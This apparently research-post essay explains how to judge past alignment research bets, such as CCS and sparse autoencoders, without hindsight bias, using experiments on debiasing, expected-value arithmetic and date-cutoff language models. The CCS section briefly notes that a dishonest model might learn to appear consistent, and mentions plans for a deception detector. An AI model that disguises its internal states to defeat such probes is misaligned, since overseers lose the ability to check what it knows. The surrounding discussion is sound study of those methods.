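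Hedden's other reason applies even when the judge has every document the decider had. People can be unsure how strongly evidence supports a conclusion, and the result can help them work that out. He imagines someone with raw data on a chemical and a rare cancer who can't remember how to do one step of the statistics. One way of doing it gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of getting the cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. If an exposed person then gets the cancer, the first calculation was almost certainly right, although the original data haven't changed. In *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*, Hedden and Dorst (2021) generalise the idea and argue that nearly all evidence is partly evidence about what it is rational to think given one's evidence.

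Hedden doubts the objection that an ideal reasoner would already know what the data supported, because even a flawless reasoner can't be certain of having made no mistake. Even if the objection is right, he adds, hindsight shifts are still the proper response for people who fall short of the ideal. He doesn't defend every shift, since people can shift too far or for reasons unconnected with the evidence, such as protecting their self-esteem.

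Kevin Dorst extends the argument to people's memories of their own opinions. In Dorst's *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* (2024), the reader guesses how likely Dorst's brother thinks it is that Dorst likes broccoli. Say the guess is 60%. Dorst then reveals that he does like broccoli, and the guess should go up, perhaps to 80% or 90%, because the brother probably knew. Dorst thinks people should treat their own past opinions in the same way. If *P*(*e*) is the probability someone gave to an event *e*, and *E* stands for their best estimate of a quantity, they show hindsight bias when

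*E*(*P*(*e*) | *e*) > *E*(*P*(*e*)),

that is, when learning that *e* happened raises their estimate of the probability they used to give it. Dorst proves that this holds exactly when they expect their earlier opinion to be positively correlated with the truth. (The covariance between the two equals the probability of *e* multiplied by the gap between the two estimates, so if one is positive, so is the other.) The condition requires some uncertainty about what the earlier opinion was, and some trust in it. Dorst thinks only a fool would lack either.

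The theorem gives the direction of the shift but not its size, and when a long shot fails, the justified shift is usually small. In 2023, the hypothetical reviewer gave SAEs a 20% chance of transforming interpretability, and in 2025 said the chance had never been above 5%. Suppose the reviewer had been evenly split between two readings of the 2023 literature, one implying a 30% chance and the other 10%. Failure was 70% likely on the first reading and 90% likely on the second, so the failure raises the reviewer's confidence in the second from 50% to 56%. The best estimate of the chance that the 2023 evidence supported falls from 20% to just under 19%.

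Much greater uncertainty would justify a larger shift. For example, a drop from 20% to 5% would be reasonable if the reviewer had been three-quarters sure that the 2023 evidence ruled success out and one-quarter sure that it made success 80% likely. Hardly anyone who says "about 20%" means that. Hedden and Dorst are right that some shift is reasonable, but their arguments don't justify a critic in recasting a respectable long shot as a hopeless one.

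### What the experiments had already allowed for

If hindsight shifts are often rational, the experiments on hindsight bias might not have found a bias at all. This would matter for verdicts as well as for probability estimates. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) reports ten experiments with 2,043 participants, in which a harmful result made people think the harm had been more probable and, as a consequence, judge negligence more harshly.

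In reply to Hedden, *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (Gerken, 2024) restates Hedden's point as two principles and argues that psychologists often already recognise them, use them in their explanations and design studies around them. On this view, there is ample evidence for both biases.

The earlier literature supports much of this. Baron and Hershey told their subjects the odds to rule out the legitimate use of results. They also noted that subjects in Fischhoff's later tasks could not use the result to infer what else the people they were judging had known, because they were trying to match the answers of students who had read exactly the same passage. In the *Hindsight bias* part of his book *Judgment and Decision Making*, Fischhoff describes his contribution as devising tasks that separate the bias from what people can genuinely learn by knowing what happened.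 Sanchirico found that legal scholars, by contrast, had neglected the rational use of results. In the large literature that applied hindsight bias to law, he came across only two mentions of it, both in footnotes.

By 1992 Hershey and Baron were criticising other researchers for calling judgment by results a bias without showing that it was one. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, objected that their argument was a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning from "bad decisions lead to bad results" and "this result was bad" to "this decision was bad". The objection applies to anyone who treats the conclusion as proved, but not to someone who only adjusts the odds by the likelihood ratio, since that adjustment follows from the rules of probability.

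Gerken's reply is strongest for experiments that stated the odds. People who know that a fair wheel gives an 80% chance of winning can't learn from one spin whether the bet was wise. So neither of Hedden's reasons can explain why participants rated the gambler lower when he lost, and that result is still evidence of outcome bias.

It is harder to tell how much of hindsight bias is irrational. Giving everyone the same passage rules out hidden evidence, but students can still be unsure how likely the passage makes each ending. Fischhoff's students divided 100% among four endings, so those who weren't told what happened gave each ending 25% on average. Suppose a student thinks it equally likely that the passage makes an ending 10% probable or 40% probable. Learning that the ending happened should raise the student's estimate from 25% to 34%. Fischhoff found shifts of about that size when he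 asked students to ignore the ending or to guess how others had answered. Being that unsure about 150 words on an unfamiliar war is not absurd. Three of the four endings were false, so even sensible inferences from them would often have misled students. The experiments still show that people who know an ending misjudge how things looked to those who didn't.

### Bets with a published record

Judges of an alignment research bet are often better placed than Fischhoff's students. Much of the evidence behind the early work on CCS and SAEs is in dated papers and forum posts, so a judge can read what the deciders read. Hedden's argument depends on hidden evidence, so it has little force here. Wittlin makes a similar point about courts, where the value of a piece of evidence depends on what else is available. For example, testimony that the red car ran the stop sign is useful until someone produces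 a video of the accident.

Even in an open field, outsiders seldom see some of what a team knew when it made its decision, such as which pilot runs it had abandoned, what the computing would have cost, or what else its staff could have done. The result is legitimate evidence about these matters, though weak evidence with failure rates like those above. A judge can also ask for the missing records. Wittlin observes that counting results as evidence pressures defendants to produce the documents that would clear them. A team with a dated planning memo can publish it, and if it clearly has one but keeps it private, a judge may reasonably draw conclusions from that.

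Dorst's argument is much weaker when someone wrote down a forecast. In the comments on *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, a LessWrong reader imagined asking a person in 2022 for probabilities on the next US presidential election and asking later what those probabilities had been. The only correct answer is the original numbers. Adjusting them towards the winner would make every forecaster look better than they were. Dorst replied that people don't always state their opinions accurately, so the adjusted estimate may be closer to what they really thought. Even if he is right, anyone scoring forecasts has to use the numbers people gave. Dorst also accepts that someone who is certain what their earlier judgment was should not shift their estimate of it.

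A written forecast shows what its author predicted, but not whether the evidence justified the prediction, so Hedden's second reason still applies to a public record. Two careful people could have read the same papers in 2023 and disagreed about how strongly success on small models suggested success on large ones, and later results might favour one of them. But Wittlin points out that using a result against a decider's estimate takes two steps. The result has to suggest that the estimate was wrong, and the error has to suggest that the estimate was unreasonable. The second step is weak in frontier research, where competent people are often wrong about things that nobody yet knows. If we learn in 2025 that a promising sign didn't hold up, we learn mostly about neural networks and only a little about how someone should have read that sign in 2023.

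A surprising failure is still a good reason to reread the old papers. Another commenter on Dorst's post said that after a big surprise people can legitimately re-examine how they reached their estimate, and may find they misjudged the evidence they had. A critic of SAEs might find, for instance, that a 2023 paper had already raised the decisive objection and that the backers never answered it. The critic could then cite that paper to argue against the decision, without relying on how the bet turned out.

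## Rebuilding the bet as it stood and estimating its value

A critic who rereads the old papers still has to settle which decision they bear on, and how they would have looked to someone who didn't know the ending. One way to do this is to rebuild the bet in seven steps:

1. Name one decision, the person or team that made it, and the date.
2. Collect evidence from before that date and nothing later.
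3. List the options that were open to the decider.
4. List the objections then in print, including the ones that proved wrong.
5. Write down a probability for each of several possible results.
6. Estimate the value of the bet and compare it with the best alternative.
7. Compare the estimate with what happened.

Most judges of a well-known bet already know how it ended, so they can't wait until step 7 to learn the result. But they can keep it out of the file and finish each step in writing before starting the next.

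### Collecting the evidence

To rebuild a bet, a judge needs to know who decided to do what, and when. An invented example is "Four people started six months of work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in March 2023." "The field bet on SAEs" is too vague, because no single person or team made that decision, and a judge who works from it can end up blaming people who started in 2023 for ignoring results that came out in 2025. A paper's publication date is a poor substitute for the decision date, because researchers usually start a project months before they publish it. A judge who uses the publication date treats the project's own findings as something the team knew when it began.

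Collecting only early sources is hard because search engines' date filters let later information through. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 questions with known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus and used Google's date filter to look for pages from before each question opened. A third of the roughly 39,000 pages they retrieved contained later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page gave strong evidence of the answer, and for 41% a page revealed it directly. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. A language model scored the pages, and its scores matched human raters' exactly on only 76% of a sample, though most disagreements were between neighbouring scores.

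Some site owners had kept updating a page under its original date. Other pages gave the wrong date, or were old articles with sidebar links to newer ones. One page listed conflicts between the US and Iran up to 2025 and included no war, so a reader could tell that there had been none by 2024. About 46% of pages contained later information when the cutoff was in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27% for 2025, so someone judging a 2022 research bet should expect a lot of it. El Lahib and colleagues recommend using frozen, time-stamped copies of web pages. This is often easy for research papers, because preprint servers keep every version and the judge can read the one online on the decision date. Forum posts need more care, since authors edit them and readers add comments for years.

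The list of options should come from the same early sources. A common mistake is to compare a disappointing method with the rival that later did well, even if few people rated the rival highly at the time or the team lacked the skills to pursue it. The team could usually also have waited or run a smaller version of the same project.

The list should include every objection published by the decision date, along with any replies. Suppose critics had published five objections to a method by then, and one turned out to be right. If someone writing later quotes only that one, it reads like a warning that the team ignored, but the team had all five in front of it and couldn't know which would matter. The sceptic's record is also relevant, because if nine in ten new methods disappoint, a person who doubts every new method will be right 90% of the time without knowing anything about any of them.

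Even a judge who has read everything will tend to remember the parts that fit the outcome. Roese and Vohs's *Hindsight bias* describes a study in which people learned that a company's stock had gone up or down, and what they then recalled about the company mostly matched the result they had heard. The paper also reports that the bias is stronger when people have a good causal story for what happened. Judges should therefore read the old papers before they read any post-mortem explaining why the method failed.

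Patent courts have a similar problem, because an invention can look obvious once someone has explained it. As Wittlin notes in *Hindsight Evidence*, judges tell jurors to look at more objective signs, such as whether other people had tried to solve the problem and failed. For a research bet, a comparable sign is whether well-informed groups with no stake in the method chose to work on it. If several did, the bet's failure probably wasn't obvious in advance, unless they were mostly copying each other.

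Interviewing the people involved can turn up useful documents, but their memories of what they expected are weak evidence, because recalled forecasts drift towards what happened, as they did after Nixon's trips. Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, report that people who never learn the right answer misremember their guesses in no particular direction, which suggests that knowing the answer causes the drift. Backers and critics may also misremember in opposite ways. Based on studies with mixed results, Roese and Vohs suggest that people who had some control over a failure tend to say nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to say they knew it all along. Averaging the two accounts won't reliably recover the truth, and a grant application or planning memo from the time is better evidence than either.

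### Imagining other results

A single probability of success is too crude for most research. For SAEs, a judge might assign probabilities to four outcomes: a complete and precise list of a model's concepts, a rough but useful tool, a failure that changes what other people work on, and nothing of use. These must add up to 100%, so a judge who now thinks failure was more likely has to say which kind of success was less likely.

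Writing these numbers down also makes the judge think about results that didn't happen, which is one of the better-supported ways to reduce hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs call it "consistently effective". In one study they describe, physicians read a patient's symptoms and then learned which of several diagnoses was correct. Those who had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less bias than those who didn't, but still some. In another study, mock jurors judged an auditor who had called a company stable six months before it failed. They were more favourable to the auditor after estimating the probability of two ways the company could have survived.

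Spoken warnings against hindsight, with nothing written down, have a mixed record. Kamin and Rachlinski's warning had no effect, but a defence lawyer's closing speech helped in a study by Stallard and Worthington that Wittlin cites. In that study, 29% of people who didn't know the result of a board's decision called it negligent, compared with 57% of those who did. The figure fell to 37% among people who knew the result but had heard the lawyer urge them not to be "Monday-morning quarterbacks".

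The evidence on research results is thinner. When Slovic and Fischhoff asked people to explain how an experiment could have had the opposite result, the bias shrank but didn't go away. Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023), in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, gave descriptions of four psychology studies to 112 online workers and 166 students. Participants who learned the results and those who didn't differed little in how surprising they found the results or how likely they thought them to replicate. Munnich and colleagues suspect this was because everyone had to explain an alternative result before answering, but they couldn't check because no group skipped that task.

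The method can also backfire. In an experiment on the British–Gurkha war, people asked for two thoughts about a different ending judged that ending more likely, but people asked for ten judged it less likely. They seem to have taken the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that the ending was implausible. Roese and Vohs therefore advise sticking to two or three. They also warn that thoughts about what might have been can make the bias worse when they explain the result by picking out one cause, as in "If she had trained harder, she would have won." "If they had compared it with a linear probe in 2023, they would have known" has the same form. A judge of SAEs would do better to write down two ways the method could have succeeded, given what people knew in 2023.

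### Choosing and briefing the graders

Kneer and Skoczeń compared several ways of helping people judge a decision fairly. Their main story is about a strawberry farmer who spends her flood-protection budget on new kitchens for her workers' lodgings. In one version no flood comes, and in the other a flood kills a worker and his two children. The table gives the difference in blame between the two versions, in standard deviations.

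| Help given to the graders | Difference without help | Difference with help |
|---|---|---|
| They estimated the chance of a flood before hearing the ending | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| They rated a lucky and an unlucky farmer side by side | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| They read two possible endings and learned which was true | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| An expert testified that the chance of a flood had been 5% | 0.70 | 0.38 |

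Estimating the chance first made no statistically reliable difference. In a second story, about a speeding driver, it didn't reduce the difference in blame at all. So a judge who has written down a probability can't assume that the final grade will be fair. The expert's figure worked best, removing most of the effect on how probable the flood seemed and how negligent the farmer seemed, even though over half of the graders still put the chance above 5%. No expert can give one correct figure for a research bet, but a judge can show the graders forecasts made at the time of the bet.

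In the side-by-side version, about 80% of people gave the two farmers the same probability and the same negligence rating. This method would be easy to copy, but *Overcoming the outcome bias* (Sezer, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) found the opposite effect. Participants judged a person with fair intentions whose action turned out badly, a person with selfish intentions whose action turned out well, or both. They gave results more weight when they judged both, although Sezer and colleagues had expected joint judgments to be fairer. The same thing happened when people recommended how to divide funds between investment managers, which is the closest of these experiments to research funding. Drawing attention to intentions before revealing the results helped reduce this bias.

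Francesca Gino, one of the four authors, denies accusations that she committed data fraud in other papers. Her co-authors told Many Co-Authors, a project that records who collected the data for her papers, that she collected none of the data for this one.

The two findings are compatible. Kneer and Skoczeń's farmers differed only in luck, so anyone who saw both could tell that luck was the only reason to rate them differently. The people in Sezer and colleagues' cases also differed in intentions, and the outcomes may have been easier to compare than the intentions. Two real research bets always differ in several ways, so rating a failed one next to a successful one could make the bias worse. It seems safer to write two versions of one decision, with the same evidence and odds, in which one succeeds and the other fails. A grader who rates the two versions differently will then notice the effect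 of the ending.

Graders who don't know the result would avoid the problem altogether. Wittlin cites a study of mock jurors who judged whether a therapist had done enough to stop a dangerous patient from harming others. Of the jurors told that the patient became violent, 24% called the therapist negligent, compared with 6% of those told there was no violence and 9% of those not told what happened. In this study, at least, the gap came mostly from jurors judging the therapist more harshly after a bad result, and withholding the result prevented that. But almost everyone who can assess a 2023 interpretability paper knows what happened to SAEs, so suitable graders would be hard to find.

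### Language models as graders without hindsight

A language model trained only on text from before the decision date would have no information about the result either, but it would be useful only if it were good at predicting research outcomes. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested this ability by giving models two ideas from the same paper and asking which had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. Leading models of the time did no better than guessing. But they also trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. That version was right on 77% of 1,585 pairs that included newer work, and it scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas.

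On 45 pairs of language-model methods, the system got 29 right, while panels of five experts, voting on topics they knew, got 22. Individual experts agreed with their panel's majority 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins. The sample is small, and choosing between two methods is a different task from predicting whether a research programme will succeed. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that anyone could have predicted a result.

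Models have since improved at related tasks. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to predict how much various changes would improve an AI system. When the model had no records of earlier experiments, the correlation between its ranking of the changes and the true ranking averaged 0.51 across five settings. When it had records from the same setting, the correlation rose to 0.77. Among 13 models tested in one setting, the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without them. A model judging a past research bet would therefore probably do much better if it were given the papers of the time.

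Past successes can mislead a forecaster, though. Records from other systems showed that adding a training algorithm called Muon had mostly helped, so a simple statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon would help a system called Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly, even without the records.

Current models can't judge old bets blind, because their training data includes the results, and telling them to ignore what they know doesn't work well. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. The models forecast better on questions whose answers had come out before their training ended than on later questions, and the instruction removed only 48% of this advantage. A check on questions from late 2024 suggests that the advantage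 didn't arise simply because the later questions were harder. A DeepSeek model whose training data covered that period did clearly better on them than GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, although the two did about equally well on questions whose answers came out after both models' data ended.

The models' written reasoning contained almost no references to later events, so reading it wouldn't have revealed the problem. The instruction removed 91% of the advantage for business but only 33% for politics. Li and colleagues think this is because widely covered events are harder to suppress. If so, the well-known results on SAEs might also be hard for a model to suppress.

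Some researchers have instead trained models from scratch on text from before a fixed date, mainly for financial forecasting. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of models with yearly cutoffs and checks the cutoffs by measuring how well each model predicts text from different years. Performance got steadily worse after the cutoff. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduces models that can also follow instructions, and presents their accuracy as a conservative lower bound on what someone could have forecast at the time.

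If such a model, given the papers of 2022, correctly predicted that a method would fail and why, this would be some evidence that the failure was foreseeable. A failure to predict this would be less informative, because the model might just be too weak. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) names two obstacles to building better models of this kind: the computing power required and the limited supply of historical text.

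Wen and colleagues' results suggest that the weakness would matter. When they gave GPT-3.5, whose knowledge ended in September 2021, the same training on research results, its accuracy rose only from 45% to 54%. That training also included papers published as late as 2024, so the trained model couldn't have judged a 2022 decision without hindsight. To do that, a model would need both its general training and its research training to stop at the decision date.

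For now, a model of this kind could provide a second estimate of the probabilities in step 5, but it couldn't replace a human judge. Its one advantage over people is that its builders could test it on hundreds of research results from after its cutoff before using it to assess CCS or SAEs. There is no similar test of how well a human expert can disregard what happened in 2025.

### The value of the bet

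Once the judge has the probabilities, the value of a bet with two possible results is

*V* = *pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* − *C*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *W* is what success would be worth, *L* is the worth of learning that the method fails, and *C* is the cost. All the amounts have to be in the same unit, such as money or years of a researcher's time. If there are more than two results, the judge multiplies each one's probability by its worth, adds these up and subtracts the cost. The bet was a good choice if *V* was at least as high as the value of the best alternative.

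If failure yields nothing useful, a programme that costs 10 and has a 10% chance of a result worth 60 returns 6 on average, a loss of 4. It would break even if the chance of success were about 17%. A judge who thinks the evidence supported 20% will call it a good bet, at least compared with doing nothing, and one who thinks it supported 10% will call it a bad one. People reading the same early papers could easily differ by that much. When reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, the fair verdict is that the decision was defensible, and a critic who wants to say more needs evidence that narrows the range.

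It is easy to overstate the value of a failure, *L*, after the fact, because "we learned a lot" is true of almost any project. Learning that a method fails is valuable if it changes what people do next, for example by stopping three other teams from trying it. In this example, a failure would have to be worth about 4.4, nearly half the cost of the programme, for the bet to break even. A backer who uses the value of failure to justify the bet should be able to say whose plans the failure would have changed.

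A failure that everyone expects teaches little. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and predict experiments, makes the same point about single experiments. A researcher who can accurately predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it and can spend the computing power on one whose result is uncertain.

A bet with a positive *V* can still be a poor choice if the same people could have made a better one. If the bet was worth 3 and the alternative was worth 8, they gave up 5 on average by choosing it. The judge also has to value the alternative as it looked at the time. Someone who uses a low, cautious estimate for the failed bet and the known result for the alternative will nearly always find that the team chose badly.

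### Paying for a test first

Many projects can start with a cheap test. Suppose the team can spend 2 of the 10 on a test, and will spend the other 8 only if the method passes. The test isn't perfect, and passes 90% of methods that work and 20% of methods that don't. The method still has a 10% chance of working, so the chance that it passes is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 27%. There are three ways the bet can end:

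| What happens | Chance | Cost | Worth of result | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The method fails the test and the team stops | 73% | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| It passes but doesn't work | 18% | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| It passes and works | 9% | 10 | 60 | +50 |

The average is 0.73 × (−2) + 0.18 × (−10) + 0.09 × 50 = 1.24. The test turns an average loss of 4 into an average gain of 1.24, even though it wrongly rejects one working method in ten, because it saves the remaining 8 in most of the cases where the method doesn't work. The bet still ends without success 91% of the time.

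The gain depends on the team being willing to stop. After a pass, the chance that the method works rises from 10% to 33%, and spending another 8 for a one-in-three chance of 60 is clearly worthwhile. After a failed test, the chance falls to about 1.4%, and spending the same 8 returns only 0.8 on average. A team that would continue either way spends the full 10 whatever the result, and loses 4 on average. Teams can always find a reason to continue, such as a flaw in the test, and sometimes the flaw is real. If the team wrote down before the test what would count as a failure, a judge can check whether they kept to it.

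The test also has to reliably separate methods that work from methods that don't. If it passed 50% of the methods that don't work instead of 20%, the staged bet would lose 0.92 on average. The bet breaks even when the test passes about 37% of them. A judge who says a team should have run a small test first therefore has to show that a good enough test was available at the time.

### The first team and the fifth

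A method can be well worth trying and still attract too many people. Suppose a method has a 30% chance of working. If it works, each team that tries it has an independent 50% chance of finding the result, which is worth 100 in total however many teams find it. The first team adds 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15. The second team makes a difference only if the first misses the result, so it adds half as much, and each further team adds half as much as the one before it.

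| Number of teams | Added by the last team | Average per team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| 2 | 7.50 | 11.25 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 7.03 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 5.81 |

If each team costs 3, five teams cost 15 and return about 29 on average, so the effort as a whole looks like a success. But the fourth and fifth teams together cost 6 and add only 2.8. Three teams would have been best. A defender who cites the average return of 5.8 per team and a critic who cites the 0.94 added by the fifth can both be right about the numbers. The average can show that the method deserved attention, but judging whether too many people worked on it requires knowing how much each additional team added.

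When all five teams start at the same time, each adds 0.94 given the other four, because removing any one of them would lose that much. Each team may still have valued its own work at 15, because it didn't know about the others or didn't take them into account. Whether that was a mistake depends on what it could have known about their plans. If the teams start one after another, the later ones also see the earlier failures. Three failures would lower the chance that the method works from 30% to about 5%, and a fourth team would then add about 2.5, which is still less than it costs.

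Real teams rarely do exactly the same thing. Later teams add more than the table suggests if the teams try different versions of a method or build tools that the others can use, and less if they all share the same mistaken assumption. Anyone judging whether a field over-invested therefore has to look at what the later teams worked on as well as how many there were.

### Comparing the estimate with the result

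The judge should look at the result last and start by checking whether it was on the list from step 5. If it was, and the judge had given it a high probability, it is no reason to lower the grade. The programme's estimated values, −4 without a test and 1.24 with one, already included a 90% chance of failure, so learning that it failed changes neither number.

If the actual result wasn't on the list, the judge should check whether anyone had described it before the decision date. If someone had, leaving it out was a mistake and the judge should add it. Otherwise, the list can stand. For example, a list for SAEs with only "complete success" and "nothing of use" would leave out the rough, partial tool that Marks expected.

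The result may also convince the judge that an earlier estimate was wrong. The judge can then change it, but should keep the original number beside the new one and cite the early source that justifies the change. Others can then see how much of the final grade came from evidence the team had and how much the judge added after learning how the bet turned out.

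## Contrast-consistent search: what the evidence supported in 2022 and 2023

Three decisions about contrast-consistent search (CCS) should be judged separately. In 2022 Collin Burns and three colleagues decided to develop the method. In early 2023, after they had published it, other researchers decided to follow it up. In December 2023 a team at Google DeepMind published strong evidence against it, and some people then had to decide whether to continue.

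### How the method works

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a language model has learned about a question without relying on what it says. A model trained to imitate human writing may repeat common mistakes, and one trained to please human raters may give false answers that the raters can't catch. Since nobody can label questions that are too hard for people, CCS uses a logical property of truth in place of labels: a statement and its negation can't both be true. It has six steps:

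1. Write out the "yes" and "no" versions of each question, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". These are a contrast pair. Record the model's activations at the last word of each.
2. Take the average activations of all the "yes" versions and subtract them from each "yes" version. Do the same for the "no" versions. This is called normalisation. Without it, the most obvious difference between the two versions would be the last word, and not which of them is true.
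3. Set up a linear probe that turns activations into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the statement is true. Call this number *p*⁺ for the "yes" version and *p*⁻ for the "no" version.
4. Adjust the probe to make the loss below as small as possible.
5. Answer each question by averaging *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻.
6. Decide whether an average above 0.5 means "yes" or "no".

The loss given earlier is the average over all pairs of a consistency term, (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))², plus a confidence term, min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)². If a probe gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no", the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05.

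The last step is necessary because a probe that gets every answer backwards can also have a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test questions and kept the more accurate one, which requires knowing the right answers. In an appendix they described a way to choose without labels, but they didn't use it in their evaluations.

### The decision to run the project

Burns and colleagues must have decided to start the project before their paper came out in December 2022, so its results can't count in favour of the decision. In December 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu had posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get an AI system to report what it knows when humans can't check the report. They treated it as a theoretical problem and wanted a solution that would hold in the worst case. Burns and colleagues thought they could make progress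 on a version of it by experimenting on existing models.

Burns (2022), in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, explained why he had thought CCS might work. He was writing after the method had succeeded, but much of the evidence he cited was older. In word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". A linear probe can separate categories of images in vision models trained without labels. And in 2016 researchers had found a gender direction in word embeddings by comparing pairs such as "she" and "he", much as CCS compares "yes" and "no". These results made it reasonable to hope that truth might be a direction too.

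People doubted the work mainly because the goal seemed out of reach. Burns writes that he hadn't been sure anyone could beat chance using unlabelled activations, and he thinks alignment researchers had neglected unsupervised methods because they seemed intractable. His account fits that of a LessWrong reviewer, who commented on his post in January 2024 and recalled expecting the work to fail and being pleasantly surprised. By then the reviewer knew that the first results had been good and the later ones disappointing, so hindsight could have distorted this memory in either direction.

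"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021) had warned that a dishonest system might learn to look consistent. A method based on consistency would then fail on the systems for which people most needed it. Burns avoided this problem by assuming that the model wasn't disguising its internal states.

CCS took few resources to test because the models already existed, the method leaves their weights unchanged, and the probe needs only a few hundred questions from each dataset. Suppose the project took one researcher a year and success was worth twenty such years. A 5% chance of success would then have been enough to break even, without counting anything the team might learn from a failure.

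On this evidence, starting the project was a good decision. Someone who cares only about the worst case could reasonably value success much less, but at this cost would have had little reason to call the project a bad bet.

### What the paper reported

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models, using ten datasets for tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive and choosing the right ending to a story. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its training data included nine of the ten datasets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the other five.

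| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Clustering by principal component | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 70.1 |
| Clustering by two-group search | 63.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 67.4 | 80.0 | 70.2 |
| Linear probe trained with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

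CCS was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than direct questioning, and its accuracy varied about half as much when the prompt was reworded. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, so CCS wasn't only finding a separate pattern for each one. Adding a series of wrong answers to the start of the prompt cut UnifiedQA's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed at about 83%.

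The same results are also a reason for caution, because T5 accounts for more than 60% of the total gain and the average gain on the other four models is under 2 points. The wrong answers greatly affected only UnifiedQA, so they only weakly tested whether CCS works when a model's answers are unreliable.

The two clustering methods are the most important comparison. They use the same contrast pairs and the same normalisation as CCS, but not its loss. One takes the difference between the activations for the two versions of each question and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most. The other looks for a direction that splits the differences into two groups. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) credit Scott Emmons with pointing out in May 2023 that such methods are 97–98% as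 accurate as CCS. Readers at the time would have seen accuracies of 69.2% and 69.8% in the CCS paper, slightly below the figures in the table, which come from a later revision.

This doesn't quite prove that consistency is irrelevant. If a direction gives the two versions of a question scores *X* and *Y*, and normalisation has set the average of each to zero, then the variance that PCA maximises is

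Var(*X* − *Y*) = E[*X*²] + E[*Y*²] − 2E[*XY*].

PCA also favours confident and consistent answers, because the quantity it maximises is large when the scores are far from zero and have opposite signs. The comparison shows that the new loss added only one or two points. Most of the performance came from the contrast pairs.

Choosing the sign on the test set had a smaller effect on the headline numbers. On a balanced set of 400 questions, random guesses would score about 52% on average if the better-scoring sign were kept. The LessWrong reviewer thought a fairer comparison would reduce the headline numbers significantly but that the results would generally hold up. The reviewer hadn't run any code and was relying on what collaborators had reported.

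### The decision to follow it up

Someone deciding in January 2023 whether to work on CCS had the paper, Burns's post and at least one detailed critique. Farquhar and colleagues cite Huben, who had argued in December 2022 that a model good at role-play might contain many truth-like features, one for each point of view it can imitate. Huben had several other objections:

- An accuracy of 71% was far too low to rely on for safety.
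- A better prompt might have closed the gap between CCS and direct questioning.
- The experiments measured whether answers were correct, which isn't the same as whether they matched what the model knew.
- Misleading prompts had hardly affected most of the models.
- Normalisation might leave a trace of the final "yes" or "no" that CCS could pick up.

Some of these objections held up better than others, but a reader in January 2023 couldn't have known which ones would. Huben didn't think the objections were fatal, and called it an open question whether anyone could find a productive use for CCS.

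Burns had been open about one of the largest gaps. He expected a future model to represent both what a human would say and what the model itself believed, and CCS might find the wrong one. He planned to list every truth-like feature and then pick out the right one. This depended on there being only a few such features, an assumption he supported with arguments but not experiments.

Well-informed people outside the project were interested. According to the LessWrong reviewer, OpenAI's alignment team was very excited by the paper. The Google DeepMind researchers who later became its main critics were also enthusiastic at first, particularly because the method needed no labels. They hoped to build a deception detector by comparing what a model said with what CCS found.

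Following up on CCS was a good decision for anyone who planned to test it before building on it. The first result was promising, the obvious tests took little effort, and very few people had run any. The Google DeepMind plan was more ambitious but still reasonable, since the team would find out along the way whether the method worked.

A long project that relied on the CCS loss itself was a weaker bet, because the clustering results already suggested that the loss contributed little. A supporter could fairly argue that unsupervised probes were still worth working on, since CCS was a first version and the 12-point gap between it and a probe trained with labels left plenty of room for improvement. But a careful reader would have started with contrast pairs and PCA, which were simpler.

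### What the follow-up work found

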